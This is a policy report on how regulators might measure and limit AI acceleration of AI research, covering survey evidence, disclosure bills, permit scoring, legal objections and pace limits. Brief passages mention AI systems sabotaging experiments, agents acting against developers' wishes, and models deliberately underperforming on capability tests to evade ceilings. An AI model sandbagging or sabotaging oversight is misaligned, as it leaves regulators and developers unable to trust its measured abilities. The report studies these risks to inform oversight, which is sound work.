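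Figures on human review are more useful for judging oversight than speed, and they can be misleading even about oversight. Suppose a researcher spends an hour a day reviewing all the code from a project, and AI then produces eight times as much. If the researcher still reviews it all in an hour, the review rate stays at 100%, but each line gets an eighth of the review time. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest also tracking how often AI-written work turns out to have defects, and testing whether reviewers catch an AI system told to sabotage an experiment.

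### The survey behind Anthropic's February risk report

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how little a staff survey can prove. In it, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, carried out in March and April, concludes that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

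The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would both have chosen this answer, so even if everyone had chosen it, the result could not have shown that the chance was very low.

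Five of the 16 employees initially gave a different answer. After contacting them, Anthropic said they had either been thinking of another threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

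Following up only the worrying answers can bias a survey toward underestimating the model, even if everyone is honest. If three people overestimate the model because they misread the question and three underestimate it for the same reason, the follow-up corrects only the first three. The wording may also have pushed answers toward underestimates. Employees were told that the survey would help to rule a higher safety level in or out, and the key question was in a table of capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

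METR also objected to the survey's focus on whether AI can replace a researcher. AI could greatly speed up research before it can do that, for example by writing all the code, running the experiments and analysing the results while people choose the direction. An applicant could truthfully report that its model can't replace anyone even if the model is making its research much faster.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. An agency deciding whether to permit a release would not have those months of public use to draw on, so it would need much better evidence from the applicant.

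Some survey faults are easy to fix. METR recommends surveying more people, using neutral wording, recording how long each person has used the model, and letting people answer "<1%" or give any percentage. It also suggests tracking algorithmic efficiency and research spending, which might give earlier warning. None of this would stop people from misjudging how much AI helps them, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did.

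### Quarterly filings and monthly reports

In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposed regular reports to the federal government on research automation. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would have the largest developers file every quarter, and also within four business days of discovering a material change. ARI based the proposal on the reporting that US law requires of listed companies.

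ARI wants the filings to rest on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of compute devoted to autonomous AI work. Developers could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI's work was worth, but only as a supplement. They would also report what share of the AI's output people reviewed, whether reviewers had enough time and information to assess it, and whether they could step in before anyone used it. Most of this would stay confidential. If a filing raised doubts, the regulator could examine the developer's records. Developers that knowingly made false statements would face penalties.

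A permit system would conflict with one part of this plan. ARI promises that no developer will "ever" be penalised for a truthful disclosure alone. If an agency used the same filings to mark down permit applications, it would penalise developers that honestly reported a large speed-up. The filings would give the agency more detailed evidence than an application form could, but the agency would have to audit them more closely than ARI may have intended.

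California's SB 27 would require developers that spend over $1 billion a year on frontier research to publish "frontier visibility reports" on their models' capabilities, their use of compute and the uplift their employees report in surveys. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the reports would be monthly and would break down compute use into reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers.

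But developers would not need independent verification of their reports until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the bill's limits on pace are due to start (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). The regulator would have no power to audit the reports in the meantime. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, so they have little reason to exaggerate its faults. Their median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher is 2027. If that forecast is right, nobody would independently check the reports until after the period when accurate figures matter most.

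Lifland and colleagues also object that developers could choose how to count computing operations. Suppose a developer has equal numbers of old and new chips. Both kinds are equally fast at high-precision arithmetic, but at low precision the new chips are four times as fast as the old ones. The developer uses the old chips for research and the new ones to serve customers. Research then takes half of its compute if operations are counted at high precision, but only a fifth if they are counted at low precision. A regulator could prevent this by requiring every developer to use the same counting method.

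### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator can check things that a written report leaves out, such as how staff use a model and whether the company's favoured measure agrees with its other data. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the state's SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but the bill lost that requirement after opponents objected. AB 1, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), would go further. The state would assign embedded evaluators to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. Developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them.

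Evaluators have already gained much more access through voluntary agreements. When METR reviewed the February risk report, it worked from documents and Anthropic's answers to its questions, and Anthropic could veto publication. In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team of six has company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's risk analysis (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026), but it can still require METR to remove some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

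Like Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have let evaluators in. They took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. A company that allows that kind of investigation may not allow one into how fast its research is going.

Even evaluators with good access may not see everything important. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems during its autumn assessment of the company's pace. For its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had to take many of the company's statements on trust, and it warned that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. A company has more reason to game a review when a permit is at stake. An evaluator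 assigned by the state would at least not depend on the company's goodwill to keep its access.

Agencies would also need enough qualified staff. METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, so repeating it every quarter at five companies would take about a dozen people. That is a small number for a government agency, but the staff would need to understand frontier research well enough to question the people doing it, and AI companies compete for the same experts. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, stressed in the EconoTimes article that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

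### Forecasts before training, tests afterwards

An agency deciding whether to permit a training run can examine the planned compute and training methods, the results of smaller experiments, and how much the developer's current models help its staff. The new model doesn't exist yet, so the agency can't test it and has to forecast both how capable it will be and how much it will speed up research.

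Either forecast could be badly wrong. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend on Anthropic's index would have expected a much weaker model than Claude Mythos Preview. The second forecast is probably harder, since the same model can help one team a great deal and another hardly at all. Suppose an agency can say only that a model will make its developer's research between 1.1 and 1.5 times as fast as it would be with the previous model. Over six months, the developer would then gain between about two and a half weeks and three months of extra progress.

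Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the following year. This helps a regulator judge the general direction, but a training permit would require an estimate for a particular model.

An agency can get much better evidence when deciding whether to permit internal use, because it can test the finished model. Evaluators could give the new model to some research teams while others kept the previous one, and compare the results before the rest of the staff got access. The trial would probably underestimate the model's long-run effect, since people need time to learn what a new model can do and to reorganise their work around it. It would also delay the developer by at least a few weeks, even if the agency then granted the permit.

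By the time a developer applies for a release permit, its own staff may have used the model for months, so the agency could examine records of real work as well as test results. But the agency would get this evidence too late to prevent most of the speed-up inside the company, and the evidence would show little about how much rivals will learn from the release. The agency would still have to forecast that from how quickly competitors copied or used earlier models.

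### Understatement, trade secrets and later audits

If acceleration counts against an application, every applicant has a reason to report a low figure, and may be able to do so without lying. METR's estimates of Anthropic's pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times its earlier pace depending on the method, so an applicant could pick a defensible method that gives a figure near the bottom of the range. An agency can limit this by choosing the method before it sees the data and also requiring results from several other methods.

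Companies also have reasons to exaggerate how fast they are moving, especially to investors and recruits. An agency could compare what an applicant tells investors and recruits with what it tells the agency, and ask for an explanation if the two differ. Employees could alert the agency to false figures, and both AB 1 and ARI's plan include protection for whistleblowers. Chan and colleagues think third parties could roughly estimate the number of researchers and the distribution of compute from public sources.

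Trade secrets are an obstacle because the most informative evidence may also be the most useful to rivals. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what it can't share publicly, and offers evaluators access instead. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that governments collect some figures confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals, including how compute is distributed and how far companies rely on AI for high-stakes decisions. But an agency couldn't use industry totals to assess a particular applicant, and the totals might not protect secrets very well either. If only three companies report, each can subtract its own figure to learn the combined figure for its two rivals.

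The agency therefore has to see each applicant's unredacted evidence and keep it secure. The public would be less able to check the agency's reasoning, but the agency could publicly list the kinds of evidence it withheld and say which conclusions depended on them, as METR did after Anthropic's redactions. A second set of reviewers with the same access could check whether the evidence supports the decision.

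Later audits could discourage applicants from understating their forecasts. The agency would record each applicant's forecast, require the applicant to keep the underlying data, and compare the forecast with what happened a year later. A wrong forecast isn't proof of dishonesty, so the auditors would have to look for signs that the company's staff had expected something different at the time. They might find something like the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. Brinsa reports that it expressed less confidence than the public version that the speed-up was below a factor of two.

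Penalties have to be large because auditors won't catch every false statement. If a company gains $500 million by understating its speed and has a one in five chance of getting caught, the fine has to exceed $2.5 billion to remove the incentive. SB 27 would allow fines of up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day. The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage, so it's unclear how much the fines would deter the largest companies.

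An audit can't undo a past speed-up, but it can help the agency judge later forecasts, since the same few companies will keep applying. If an applicant forecast a 10% speed-up last time and the audit found 40%, the agency can trust its next forecast less.

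## How could a permitting agency score acceleration?

Once an agency has estimated how much an applicant would speed up AI progress, it needs a rule for turning that estimate into a decision. The Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, proposed one in a model bill (a draft law for legislators to adapt). Under the bill, a new federal agency would score permit applications on a list of criteria, including the danger that an AI system could itself advance AI capabilities.

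### The 2024 and 2025 model bills

The Center for AI Policy announced the first version of its bill in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and Mowshowitz reviewed it section by section. Systems trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would initially face no restrictions. Developers of systems above that threshold would have to test them every month for new capabilities. A system would need permits if it scored 80% on any one of a set of benchmarks, or if it was at or very near the frontier. The bill has four kinds of permit, and a developer would have to apply again after any substantial change.

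| Permit | What it covers | Some of the criteria in Mowshowitz's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One collection of chips | Checks on customers, cybersecurity, protection against theft |
| Training | One system, with its features declared in advance | A compute budget, a theory that predicts capabilities, a plan for surprises |
| Model weights | Possession of one model's trained parameters | Protection against theft, how dangerous the weights are |
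| Deployment | One final version, for one set of users | Evidence of alignment, ability to shut the system down, danger of advancing AI capabilities |

A randomly chosen panel of three judges would score each application within 60 days, with help from technical evaluators. The panel could approve it, refuse it or attach conditions, and the developer could appeal to a board and then to the courts. The bill lists what the panel should consider but leaves the weights and the passing score to the agency, which would review its criteria at least once a year.

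Mowshowitz's summary lists the acceleration criterion only under deployment. A developer with permits for training and model weights might therefore be able to use a model in its own research before anyone scored the model on acceleration, unless the developer's staff counted as a set of users. Mowshowitz counts eight deployment considerations in the bill, so acceleration would make up an eighth of the score if all eight had equal weight.

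The bill treats the most dangerous systems separately. The agency would have 12 months to define an "extremely high-concern" system and 30 months to set requirements for deploying one. It would have to consider, among other things, whether the developer had mathematical proof of alignment and whether the system was inherently unable to speed up science or engineering enough to threaten national security. Mowshowitz expects any system that belongs in this tier to fail, so in practice the test would ban such systems until safety methods improve. Acceleration would lower a high-concern system's score, but it could block the deployment of an extremely high-concern one.

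The 2025 version of the bill relies more on auditors than on scores. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025), independent auditors would have to certify that a system had enough safeguards against catastrophe. A federal office would review the audit before issuing a deployment permit, and could demand more safeguards. The bill exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training. The announcement doesn't mention acceleration, and an auditor checking safeguards might not consider the pace of research unless the law required it. The center called the bill ambitious by the standards of Congress, but close to the minimum needed to protect humanity.

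### Objections to marks and discretion

Mowshowitz supports permits for the most capable models and thought the 2024 criteria were a good start, but he didn't want the agency to add them up. He feared that it would approve a system for meeting, say, seven criteria out of ten, and that a developer would spend a fortune on a model and try to score well on everything without knowing what would get it approved. He would have made more of the criteria fixed requirements.

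He was also uneasy about scoring applicants on their resources, abilities and reputation, since an administration could use those scores to refuse a company it disliked or to keep out newcomers. But he didn't think fixed rules solved the problem. A company can follow the letter of a rule and defeat its purpose, so rules that leave no room for judgement have to be much stricter to give the same protection.

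The bill would also have made stricter scoring criteria hard to undo. If the agency tightened a criterion, a court could not weaken it without "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so posed no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. A reader of Mowshowitz's *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* called the rulemaking procedure a one-way ratchet, because the agency could make permits harder to get almost at will but had to justify making them easier. If the agency raised the weight of acceleration from 10 points to 30, a developer that thought this excessive would have to prove that a lower weight was safe, which is very difficult when nobody can measure the danger of a month's acceleration.

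Under the proposed penalties, a developer that expected a refusal might also do better not to apply. Training a model after a refusal would be a felony with 10 to 25 years in prison, while using or improving one without ever applying would be a misdemeanour.

Since then, the US government has begun to hold back models without published criteria. Mowshowitz, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, writes that formal procedures limited to the leading laboratories' biggest models would be good and perhaps already necessary, but that improvised decisions favour companies with connections. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts whenever a president restricts a model. Even a crude scoring scheme, if published, would at least give a refused company specific criteria to challenge.

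Some critics reject pre-approval altogether. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) argues that the government's testing centre should collaborate with companies rather than control their releases.

### Is a permit a prior restraint on speech?

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the 2024 bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a rule or order that blocks speech before it is published, instead of punishing it afterwards. US courts presume that most prior restraints violate the First Amendment, but they have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech.

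*Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (Barthold, 2026) argues that most current proposals for AI rules restrict content and would fail strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test. A court might treat an acceleration criterion more leniently, because it is about how much research a model can do, whereas Barthold's examples, bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI, are about what a model tells people. However, Salib warns in the *Washington University Law Review* that if AI outputs are protected speech, safety laws generally will face the most demanding tests, because they have to limit what AI systems can output.

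Mark and Scher (2025) reply in *Governing AI R&D* that a permit system can be constitutional even if the First Amendment applies. They think the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They class licensing as an "administrative" prior restraint, which courts can accept if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. The paper also appears as Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025). In a note on that version, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supervised the project, describes the paper as a starting point on a subject outside the institute's expertise.

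By these criteria, the 2024 bill does fairly well on speed and appeals but lacks clear standards, which also bothered Mowshowitz. An agency could address much of both objections by publishing its method, scale and pass mark before anyone applies.

Some ways of scoring acceleration are harder to defend in court than others. If an agency refused a permit because the release would show rivals which methods work, it would come close to suppressing research findings, which Mark and Scher call a "classic" prior restraint. The government would then have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to show this when it tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers. It did persuade a district court to block a magazine article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information.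 A few months of faster AI progress would probably not meet that standard. The agency would face less legal risk if it counted only how developers use the model in research, not what rivals might learn from its existence.

### Turning an estimate into a mark

Take an invented application. A leading developer has finished a new model and wants one permit to use it in its own research and to sell access to it. Leaving aside what rivals would gain from the release, the agency can estimate

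months brought forward = (multiplier − 1) × months of use × share due to the applicant.

The multiplier compares the speed of research using the new model with its speed using the developer's previous one. The months of use are counted until the next model is ready. The share accounts for rivals who would reach the next capability anyway. Suppose a refusal would delay the applicant by 1.8 months, but a rival would reach the same capability 1.2 months after the applicant's original date. The refusal would then delay the capability by only 1.2 months, so the applicant's share is 1.2/1.8, or two thirds.

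The agency also needs a scale. Here an application gets 10 points if it brings nothing forward and loses them evenly until it reaches zero at three months:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Months of use | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Applicant's own gain, in months | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Share due to the applicant | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| Months brought forward | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
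| Mark out of 10 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

The same model can get nearly full marks or none, depending on which column's estimates the agency accepts. This range is somewhat too wide because the outer columns each combine two extreme guesses. If the low multiplier and the low share each had a 1 in 10 chance and were independent, the chance of both would be 1 in 100.

The average is a better summary than the central figure. If the three columns have chances of 25%, 50% and 25%, the average is 1.4 months, which is above the central figure because the high estimate is much further from the centre than the low one. If every extra month does equal harm, the agency should score the average, which gives a little over 5 points. If a large jump does disproportionate harm, the agency should give the high estimate more weight.

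The scale stops at zero, so a model that brought the next capability forward by three years would score zero, the same as one that brought it forward by three months.

### Four designs for one application

Assume that the applicant earns 85% of the marks on everything other than acceleration. The agency could use its estimate in at least four ways:

| Design | Central estimate, 1.2 months | High estimate, 3.0 months |
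|---|---|---|
| Added points: acceleration carries 10 of 100, pass mark 70 | Passes with 82.5 | Passes with 76.5 |
| Gate: no more than two months | Passes | Refused |
| Condition: no use in AI research | Passes, with most of the gain removed | Passes, with most of the gain removed |
| Shared allowance: six months a year, of which others have used four | Passes and leaves 0.8 months | Refused, or has to wait or scale back |

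**Added points.** The applicant earns 76.5 of the 90 points for other criteria, so it clears the pass mark of 70 even with zero for acceleration. Acceleration can change the outcome only for applicants with at least 60 but fewer than 70 of those 90 points. If the agency raised the weight to 18 points, this applicant would fail with a zero for acceleration, but one with full marks elsewhere would still pass unless the weight exceeded 30.

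A points system also lets applicants make up for acceleration by doing better on other criteria. Each month of acceleration lowers an applicant's score by 3.3 points, which it can recover by raising its other marks by about four percentage points. Some of these trades make sense, because good monitoring makes fast research less dangerous. But the 2024 bill also counts plans for liability insurance, and a better insurance plan doesn't give anyone more time to prepare for the next model.

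The agency could treat acceleration as a **gate**, meaning that no other merit can offset a failure. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, proposes a licensing system with the rule "No AIs Improving AIs". Taken literally, this rule would exclude the coding models that every leading developer now uses. Anthropic has also proposed a form of gate, but for safety tests in general. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the government could block or reverse deployments that fail under Anthropic's plan, while the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block anything.

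A two-month threshold treats accelerations of 1.9 and 2.1 months completely differently, although no agency could tell them apart. Applicants near the threshold would have a strong reason to make their models look weaker. The 2024 bill would have made it a misdemeanour to sabotage a benchmark score to avoid scrutiny, a penalty Mowshowitz thought far too lenient. A developer could also split one large improvement into three updates that each bring progress forward by one month, and get all three approved.

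These problems shrink when the effect is very large. If a model made research 5 to 10 times as fast for six months, the developer would gain 24 to 54 months of extra progress. The estimate is still very uncertain, but both ends are far above any plausible limit. A gate therefore suits something like fully automated research much better than an ordinary new model.

The agency could grant a permit that lets the applicant sell the model but forbids its use in AI research. This would remove most of the applicant's own gain while still letting customers use the model. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could similarly ban particular uses, and the 2024 bill allowed conditions such as outside audits and limits on compute.

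A condition on research use also avoids a problem with rules that only restrict release. Helen Toner of CSET, in an article on the website of the advocacy group Encode, argues that extra barriers to release would lengthen the time when only the company has access to the model. The condition instead restricts the company's internal use while outsiders get to examine the model.

But the condition has to apply to customers as well. In the example, the applicant would reach the next capability in 6 months using its new model, and the rival would reach it in 7.2. If the rival buys access and works 10% faster, it gets there in about 6.5 months. A ban on the applicant alone would then delay the capability by only about half a month instead of 1.2 months, and would put the rival in the lead. The applicant could forbid customers to use the model for frontier research, but it would have trouble enforcing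 this, just as companies already have trouble enforcing bans on distillation.

The agency also has to define AI research, because the same model might write both billing software and software for training AI models. Records of use would help distinguish these uses, though staff could still take ideas from one task to the other.

**A shared allowance.** The agency could decide how much acceleration to allow across the industry each year and deduct each approved model's share from the total. This would catch many small speed-ups that a gate would miss, including the three one-month updates. But each decision would also depend on how much of the allowance other companies had already used. The applicant's model would pass if two months of the allowance were left, but an identical model might fail in December if only one month of it remained. Developers would hurry to apply early in the year unless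 the agency auctioned the allowance or reserved part of it for later applicants.

### Who should bear the doubt?

With a limit of two months, the decision on the hypothetical application depends on who has to prove what. Under the probabilities assumed above, the model has a 25% chance of bringing progress forward by more than two months. The agency must grant the permit if it has to show that the model is more likely than not to exceed the limit, but must refuse if the applicant has to show with 90% confidence that the model will stay under it.

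Mowshowitz thought the 2024 bill gave companies too many chances, because a developer refused a permit could try the appeals board and then the courts. He thought the main priority should be never to approve a dangerous model by mistake. Mark and Scher's safeguards, by contrast, require the government to justify a refusal where speech is involved.

An agency can split the burden of proof with the applicant. The applicant holds the evidence, so it should have to supply it, and the agency could assume the high figure for anything the applicant withholds or doesn't test. The agency would then have to use the resulting range to justify any refusal. This gives the applicant a reason to produce better evidence. If a controlled trial showed that the model's multiplier was between 1.2 and 1.3, even the high estimate would fall to 1.8 months and the model would pass the gate.

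How strict the agency should be also depends on the consequences of a mistake. If it wrongly refuses an ordinary model, customers wait longer for some improvements, while a wrong approval gives people up to three months less to prepare. Neither mistake is obviously worse. But wrongly approving a model that might automate research completely could be impossible to reverse, so it would make sense to put the burden of proof on the applicant as far as the courts allow.

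### Safety research and small developers

The agency can give credit for moving resources, because that changes the estimate, but it shouldn't give credit for a promise that a model will speed up safety research.

Suppose the applicant moves a fifth of its research labour, both human and AI, and a fifth of its research chips from capabilities to safety. Greenblatt's rule for combining labour and compute then puts its capability research at 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 times the old pace. Its own gain over six months falls from 1.8 months to about a week. If it moves only the chips, the gain is still about one month. The agency could write the commitment to move both into the permit and audit it. Auditors would have to watch for capability work labelled as safety, and some real safety research will help capabilities anyway.

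A ban on research use could exempt safety work in the same way. The exemption would be easiest to police if a separate team did the work on its own computing account and the developer needed permission to train its next model on the results.

A small developer well behind the leaders would get nearly full marks on an acceleration criterion, because its share is close to zero. Providing evidence would be a bigger burden, since a start-up could not afford a large controlled trial. The agency could assume that developers below a spending threshold, such as the $1 billion in the 2025 bill, cause no acceleration unless it has evidence otherwise.

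The most likely exception is a small company with a much more efficient training method that larger rivals could copy. But giving the company a lower score for its ideas would raise the most serious form of the free-speech problem.

The criterion would mainly lower the leading developer's score. If that developer is also the most careful, the lower score could help a less careful rival catch up. In the racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a smaller lead also makes the leader take fewer precautions. This is another reason to prefer conditions that apply to every company with a comparable model over a scoring penalty that applies only to the leader.

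### Growth-inducing effects in environmental review

Environmental law has long dealt with projects that do little harm themselves but make other projects possible. Under the guidelines to the California Environmental Quality Act, an environmental impact report has to discuss how a project could directly or indirectly foster economic or population growth, including by removing obstacles to it. The guidelines give the example of a larger wastewater plant, which might allow more construction in the area it serves. They also warn agencies not to assume that growth is necessarily good, bad or unimportant.

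A frontier model resembles the wastewater plant, since much of its effect comes from what others can build afterwards. But California agencies don't score growth. They study it along with a project's other effects, adopt feasible measures to reduce significant harm, and can approve a project with serious remaining harm if they explain why the benefits are greater. Of the four designs, this is closest to a permit with conditions. The guidelines also let an agency stop analysing an effect if it finds, after a thorough investigation, that the effect is too speculative. Applicants for training permits could benefit from a similar rule, since their models don't exist yet.

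Federal law requires less. In *Seven County*, decided in May 2025, the US Supreme Court considered an 88-mile railway to Utah's oil-producing Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board had approved the line without fully analysing the extra drilling at one end and the extra refining at the other. An appeals court overturned the approval, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision by 8 votes to 0. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court held that the National Environmental Policy Act did not require the board to consider projects "separate in time or place" from the railway, and that the appeals court should have deferred more to the board. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes that three of the eight justices agreed only with the result.

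A later AI model is also a separate project, which another company may build years afterwards. If Congress told an agency only to consider a model's "effects", the agency could cite this case to leave out acceleration, and its critics would probably lose in court. The case interprets one statute, however, so Congress could still write acceleration into another, though it would need to do so explicitly. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Holds That Agencies Have Substantial Discretion*, the ruling leaves open how far agencies may choose to consider such effects. An agency that refused permits because of them without clear authority would invite a lawsuit.

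The Court's reasoning also helps define what an AI agency should count. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Limits Scope of Environmental Review Under NEPA* explains that drilling and refining were separate from the railway partly because the board didn't regulate them. An AI agency, by contrast, would regulate the later model, and could examine its dangers when the developer applied for that permit. If it also counted those dangers against the current model, it would count them twice. But no later permit can restore lost time, so the agency should score the current model on how many months sooner the later one would arrive, and leave the later model's other risks for its own application.

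### Pollution increments under the Clean Air Act

The US Clean Air Act already uses a shared allowance. In areas where the air is still clean, it limits how far pollution may rise above a baseline. The annual average for sulphur dioxide, for example, may rise by up to 20 micrograms per cubic metre in most of these areas, but by only 2 in large national parks. A major new plant has to show that its emissions, together with other increases since the baseline date, will stay within this limit, called an "increment". Early applicants can use up most of the increment, though a later one can free some by cutting emissions at an existing plant.

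The law also requires every major new plant to use the best available pollution controls, however much of the increment is left, and requires total pollution to stay below national limits. It therefore combines three of the four designs: conditions, an allowance and a gate. An AI agency could do the same by requiring security and monitoring from every frontier developer, limiting total acceleration, and refusing any model that would automate research completely.

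The fixed baseline is also worth copying. If an agency compares each model only with the one before, the baseline rises with every approval. Suppose four models in a row each make research 15% faster than the last. Together they would make it 1.75 times as fast, but each model, used for six months, would bring progress forward by no more than 0.9 months, so each would pass a two-month gate and score at least 7 out of 10. With a fixed baseline, the agency would see the whole increase.

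An annual allowance would be much looser than an air increment, which doesn't renew each year. Allowing six extra months of progress every year would let the industry make 18 months of progress every 12 months, or 1.5 times its baseline pace, indefinitely. A one-time allowance of six months would keep the frontier from ever getting more than six months ahead of its baseline path.

Pollution from two plants roughly adds up to a total that monitors can check, but the months by which each developer brings a capability forward can't be added in the same way. In the earlier example with developers A, B and C, an allowance based on separate estimates would deduct two months, although the three together brought the capability forward by twelve. Counting each developer's own gain without adjusting for rivals can instead overstate the total. If three developers running level each gain 1.8 months,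 the agency deducts 5.4 months, though the frontier has moved forward by only 1.8.

Shapley values would add up correctly, but to calculate them the agency would have to forecast when the capability would arrive for every possible combination of developers. That means 8 forecasts for three companies and 32 for five, each at least as uncertain as the single forecast in the invented application. Research compute also adds up across companies, and it leaves records to audit, so a shared allowance would be much easier to run if the agency measured it in compute.

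## Would limits on pace work better than judging each application?

A regulator that limits the pace of every large developer doesn't have to estimate how much one model will speed up the arrival of the next. It also avoids a basic weakness of refusing individual permits, which is that the nearest rival soon reaches the same capability. But a general limit doesn't account for how dangerous or useful each model is, and companies would gain a lot by getting around it.

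### Four ways to limit pace

| Limit | How it works | Part of the feedback it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute cap | A developer may use only a set share or amount of its computing power for research and training | Experiments, training and AI researchers, which all need chips |
| Waiting period | A developer may not use a new model in its research until a set time has passed | The step from a better model to faster research |
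| Ceiling on capability gains | A developer's best model may improve by only a set amount each year | The resulting gain, whatever caused it |
| Research tax | A developer pays extra for the chip time it uses for research | The same inputs as a cap, through their price |

To enforce a **research compute cap**, an auditor has to know how developers use their chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that developers log every job, classify it by whether it helps improve AI capabilities, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. In the paper's example, a developer cuts the share of compute that goes to improving capabilities from about two thirds to a fifth, and uses most of the freed chips to serve customers.

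Under Greenblatt's rule for combining labour and compute, a cap on the share of compute used for capability research slows that research more as AI takes over the work. Suppose a developer uses 64% of its compute for capability research and a new cap allows only 15%, which cuts its research compute to 23% of what it was. If people did all the work, research would go about half as fast. If AI did all of it, research would go only 23% as fast, because the developer would also have to run fewer AI researchers.

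A percentage cap still lets research compute grow with the developer's total compute. If the total grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's stock of AI chips, then after about 15 months the developer would have as much research compute as it had before the cap.

During a **waiting period**, a developer has to use its older models, so the effect on its research depends on how much better the new ones are. If the speed-up from AI doubles every *D* months, a developer using models *L* months old does research at 2^(−L/D) times the speed it could otherwise reach. The table shows how far its research speed would fall at first.

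| Waiting period | Speed-up doubles every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3% | 5% | 15% |
| 60 days | 11% | 20% | 50% |
| 90 days | 16% | 29% | 64% |

The falls would shrink later, because slower progress leaves the older models less far behind. But a waiting period clearly has a much larger effect during a rapid feedback loop than in ordinary times. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that this could make a waiting period acceptable to people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast, since they would expect the wait to have little effect. A waiting period would also let the public use a new model before the developer's own researchers could, which gives outsiders more time to find problems.

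A **ceiling on capability gains** limits the pace of progress directly. Between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at about 14 points a year. A ceiling of 7 points a year would halve that pace. If a training run produced a model 3.5 points above the ceiling, the developer would have to hold it back for six months.

Developers could respond by making their models do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by giving a model extra training on research tasks, which should bring out any hidden ability. A ceiling also becomes harder to enforce the longer it holds. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* points out that chips and algorithms keep improving, so more companies and countries can afford to reach the ceiling, and anyone who breaks it makes a bigger jump.

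With a **research tax**, the government sets the price of research and lets developers decide how much to do. If an hour on a chip costs $2 and the tax is 50%, developers will drop research that is worth less than $3 an hour to them. The same essay argues that taxes suit harms that grow smoothly, such as disruption to jobs, while caps suit harms that could arrive suddenly. A developer that expects to win an enormous market might pay almost any tax, and will probably be willing to pay more as AI gets more valuable. The essay therefore recommends a hard cap on total research compute, a tax that rises as a developer gets closer to the cap, and a limit on the size of any one training run as a backstop.

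A limit on training runs would do much less by itself. Epoch AI found that final runs accounted for a small share of research spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the money went to experiments and other work that such a limit would not cover.

### What California's SB 27 would do

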